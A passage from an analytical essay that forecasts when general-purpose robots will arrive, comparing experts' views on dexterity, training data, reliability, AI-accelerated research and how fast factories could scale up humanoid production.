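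There is no comparable trend for robot arms. METR lists detailed results from RLBench, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, among the data it would like. In a September 2026 version of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still expects time horizons for economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

### Whether better language models will bring dexterity

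Cotra thinks inadequate AI holds robots back more than inadequate hardware does, and she believes the same was true of self-driving cars. If she is right, better general-purpose models could make existing robots useful. GPT-6 Astra's results partly support her view, since it outscored specialised policies in simulation without robot training. Anthropic found a similar trend in models that supervise a specialised policy. Its older models interfered and lost most of the policy's performance, while the best recent ones preserved most of it.

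Computer use is another encouraging precedent for robotics. In one test that METR examined, more than 75% of a sample of failed attempts included inaccurate mouse clicks, often after the model had planned the right steps. A robot has much the same problem when its model plans the right steps but its gripper misses the object. Computer use was about two years behind programming, but its time horizon was growing at a similar rate.

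Lee doubts that robots' bodies are good enough. He argues that dancing is hard for people but fairly easy for robots, while picking something up without crushing it requires exactly the right force. According to Hindustan Times, the best robot hands now match human hands in dexterity but not in sensitivity, as a person can easily find a single grain of sand by touch.

Robots have sometimes managed with simpler hardware than experts thought they needed. The designer of the challenges that Physical Intelligence attempted told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do. The robots' success supports Cotra's view of robot bodies, but they learned each task from demonstrations, so it does not show that language models will supply the skill.

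Remote control can help show whether a robot is limited by its body or its software. If a skilled person can do a job by steering the robot, its body is good enough and the software needs to improve. Experienced operators succeeded in about 80% of attempts to fold shirts with industrial arms they had never used for the task, but a person steering the home robot NEO took two minutes to fold one piece of clothing. The main limit therefore probably differs from robot to robot. The test also slightly understates what the bodies can do, because operators usually can't feel what the robot touches.

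The precision tasks in RoboDojo, where Astra succeeded 4% of the time, are a good place to look for change. If a general-purpose model beat the specialised policies on these tasks with the same harness and no demonstrations, forecasts like Gajewski's would become much more credible. If later models kept improving on open-ended tasks but stayed near 4% on precision tasks, forecasters should expect dexterity to take longer.

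### Whether physical data will be the limit

Ken Goldberg's estimate of a 100,000-year data gap is the best-known argument that robots will run short of training data. Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, summarises a stronger version from Rodney Brooks, who argues that human hands rely on touch signals today's sensors can't record, so collecting more of the same data wouldn't supply them. She says the usual reply is that robots can use other sensors instead, as self-driving cars use lidar to make up for what their cameras lack.

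Levine expects robots to collect much of the missing data once they are useful enough to sell. A fleet of 10,000 robots, each working 20 hours a day, would record 73 million hours of data a year, or about 8,300 years' worth. The fleet would take 12 years to reach Goldberg's figure, or less than four if it doubled in size every year.

People can also teach working robots without controlling them remotely. While developing π0.5, Levine's team found that once the model was good enough, they could improve it by telling it what to do next, for example to put the cup in the sink. A robot that works alongside people could receive many such instructions in an ordinary day.

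Hours alone don't guarantee variety, however. AgiBot's robots loaded and moved tablets at a factory in Nanchang for several days in June 2026, and Vedomosti counts 64,828 operations during a 64-hour broadcast. Nearly all of them must have been the same few movements. Vedomosti also cites a Reuters example of a robot that learned a job at one workstation but failed at the next, where the equipment, lighting and position of the parts were slightly different. Companies pay for variety. Asimov, a start-up in San Francisco, sends cleaners wearing sensors into people's homes and gives the first three hours free, because it values recording a new home more than a return visit.

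A useful measure would be how much new data a robot needs to succeed, say, 95% of the time at a task it wasn't trained on, in a building it has never entered. If that amount kept falling from one model to the next, it would seem feasible for developers to collect enough data. If it levelled off, or if robots kept failing at tasks that depend on touch however many demonstrations they received, Brooks's argument would look much stronger. Figure could provide some of this evidence by repeating its 30-home trial with tasks it had left out of pretraining.

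### How long the last failures take to remove

Lee is pessimistic partly because he has watched machines that seemed nearly finished fall short of wide use. About ten years ago, he says, Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. Six years before the debate, he saw delivery robots from the company Starship at a university in Virginia and thought they would soon be everywhere. The robots worked well, and the company has grown a lot, but most places still don't have them. Lee suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profit margins kept them from spreading further.

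Going from 99% to 99.99% reliability means making failures 100 times rarer, which takes about 6.6 doublings of the average time between failures. If each doubling takes 20 months, as METR estimated for Tesla, the improvement takes 11 years. At four months per doubling, similar to the recent pace in software, it takes just over two years. Forecasters can therefore start from the same robot and get very different dates by choosing different trends, which may help explain the gap between Levine's five years and Lee's several decades.

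Levine accepts that manipulation is in some ways much harder than driving, but he expects it to spread more easily because a robot that folds a shirt badly can notice, try again and learn from the mistake, while a driver can't safely learn by having accidents. Levine also points out that perception was poor in 2009, when Google began its car project, and that models can now make sensible guesses in unfamiliar situations, for example about what a "slippery floor" sign means.

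The ability to recover from mistakes makes a large difference over months of housework. Suppose a robot handles 100 objects a day for six months, or about 18,000 in all. At 99% success with no recovery, it needs help 180 times, about once a day. If it fixes 90% of its failures, it needs help 18 times. Without recovery, it would need a 99.9% success rate to do as well. But recovery works only for mistakes the robot can undo, and it may not be able to undo a mistake with a glass, a hot pan or someone's medicine.

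Factory results partly support both views. Vedomosti reports that AgiBot's robots reached 99.99% in the Nanchang trial, which would mean six or seven failures in all. AgiBot ran the trial itself, on a fixed line. Apptronik's Apollo 2 reached 96% at Mercedes-Benz plants.

In a ten-hour contest in May 2026, a Figure robot sorted 12,732 parcels, while a person who took lunch and toilet breaks sorted 12,924. Rivière and Denain had described an earlier Figure robot doing similar work at about a quarter of an average worker's speed, so speed has improved a great deal. However, a Vedomosti reporter saw the contest robot misplace two parcels in five minutes. At its average pace it would have handled about 106 in that time, which implies an error rate of roughly 2%, though a sample this small is consistent with rates from 0.2% to 7%.

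Independent records of how often people help robots in ordinary homes would be the most useful evidence here. If the time between interventions doubled every few months across several releases, and the company did not restrict the robots to easier jobs, Levine's date would look reasonable. A doubling time closer to two years would favour Lee.

### Whether AI that does research will speed up robotics

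Cotra's ten-year forecast assumes that AI will become much more intelligent and that companies will automate software and physical work at the same time. AI can already help with much of robotics research, such as writing control programs and building simulated rooms. A more capable system might also find better training methods, which would help every robot at once.

The obstacle is that a robot still has to try things in real time. If a share f of a project is work that AI can do s times faster, and the rest stays the same, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

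1/((1 − f) + f/s).

In Anthropic's Project Fetch, Claude was about 20 times as fast as the previous year's best team at the parts it could do alone. If such work were half of a robotics project, a 20-fold speed-up would make the whole project only 1.9 times as fast, and even doing that work instantly would only double the speed. If better simulators raised the share of such work to 90%, the project would go 6.9 times as fast. The overall speed-up therefore depends heavily on whether simulation can replace physical trials, which it has done much better for running than for handling cloth. A laboratory can also run more robots side by side, but it has to buy and maintain them.

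Another problem, Lee argues, is that much practical knowledge isn't written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that knowledge because automating chip production is profitable, and that more intelligent systems will work out the rest by reading and by trial and error. Her first point is convincing for chip factories but less so for the thousands of smaller suppliers whose work AI companies have less reason to study. Cotra, however, expects general-purpose robots to do most of those jobs.

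If research speeds up, the first sign should be a drop in the time it takes to get a robot from its first attempt at a new task to a given success rate. Developers could publish the calendar time, staff hours and robot hours separately. If staff hours fell sharply while calendar time barely changed, AI would be saving robotics companies money without bringing capable robots much closer. A sharp fall in both calendar time and robot hours would be a reason to make most of the dates in the table earlier.

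### How fast factories could build robots

Even very capable robots would take time to manufacture. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, with output doubling every six months. At that rate, factories would build about 75 million a year by 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust this trend, because the starting numbers were tiny and most buyers wanted robots for research or marketing.

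For a better estimate, they looked at how much past emergencies accelerated production. American fighter-plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War effort and 2.8-fold a year during it. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2. They then imagined a surge in demand at the end of 2027, when the world might be building 200,000 humanoids a year and doubling output every nine months, which is about 2.5-fold growth a year. The surge would raise annual growth to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold, enough for output to reach roughly 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

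Their estimates in the table are lower because they also considered factories and parts. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and more than two years in most Western countries. Converting a car plant can take as little as six months. Building 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a simple humanoid needs six, so current output could supply 500,000 humanoids a year if nobody else bought any. More dexterous hands could triple the number each robot needs. But reducers are far easier to make than computer chips, and Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10-fold to 30-fold if demand suddenly surged.

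These estimates assume that people run the expansion. In the AI 2027 ending where the race between AI developers continues, the United States instead has a superintelligent AI direct rapid industrialisation and robot manufacturing. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project describes how this might work in an interview that Rodriguez summarises for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Car factories would convert to making robots, and AI in a data centre would steer those robots as they weld and build. As an intermediate step, AI could coach unskilled workers through construction jobs by phone.

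A commenter on *How quickly could robots scale up?* expects at least about five times the wartime pace if superintelligence is involved at every stage. Another commenter doubts that every car plant would convert, since people would still want cars. The same commenter says that estimates based on the weight of cars and robots should allow for a robot's greater variety of motors and joints. Better planning could shorten construction and reduce mistakes, but concrete still has to set and machine tools have to arrive, so a multiple of wartime speed is little more than a guess.

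Binder's estimate concerns the whole economy. He uses data on American industry to work out how fast an economy could grow if machines supplied all the labour. In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, he defends a doubling time of roughly a year even with heavy regulation, and argues that shortages of raw materials wouldn't be a hard barrier. A simplified version shows the reasoning. If machines and buildings produce r times their own value each year, the economy reinvests a share s of that, and a share d of the machines and buildings wears out, they grow at a yearly rate of

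g = sr − d, with a doubling time of ln 2/g.

With invented values of r = 0.8, s = 1 and d = 0.1, growth is 70% a year and the doubling time is about one year. Binder's detailed calculation also accounts for what each industry must buy from the others. Robot production alone could double faster than this for a while, as it does in Denain and Rivière's scenario, because it can take motors, metal and workers from the rest of the economy. Some people think even Binder's pace is slow. A comment on *The Industrial Explosion* proposes growing biological robots, since fruit flies can double their mass in one to three days, but nobody has built such robots.

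Binder's calculation covers the speed of growth after robots can do all physical work, but not when they will reach that point. Someone could therefore accept it in full and still agree with Lee's median of 50 years.

Lee's main objection to fast scale-up is durability. He agrees that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production starts, but a robot that must return to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out isn't worth buying. The number of working robots eventually levels off at yearly production multiplied by working life. A million robots a year that last five years each give a fleet of five million, but if they last only a month, the fleet never exceeds about 83,000. Reflex, an American robot maker, wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends, which is nearly four years of use for a joint that bends once every five seconds, 20 hours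 a day.

Much of the expansion would probably happen in China. MERICS's *Embodied AI* (2026) finds that the Chinese industry is quickly bringing its hardware supply chain into the country and benefits from its lead in electric vehicles, but still depends on Nvidia's chips and software. The average price of a humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, according to Hindustan Times. Projections for 2040 range from tens of millions of humanoids to a billion or more, according to an S&P Global report on copper supply quoted by Daily Maverick.

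Reducer orders and the time robots work between repairs would be better guides than announced factory capacity. Denain and Rivière's higher estimates would become more realistic if reducer makers began expanding well beyond the fourfold increase the two expect by 2030. If customers' robots also ran for years between major repairs, Lee's argument would be much weaker. If shipments rose but robots did not last longer, factories would mostly be replacing broken robots.
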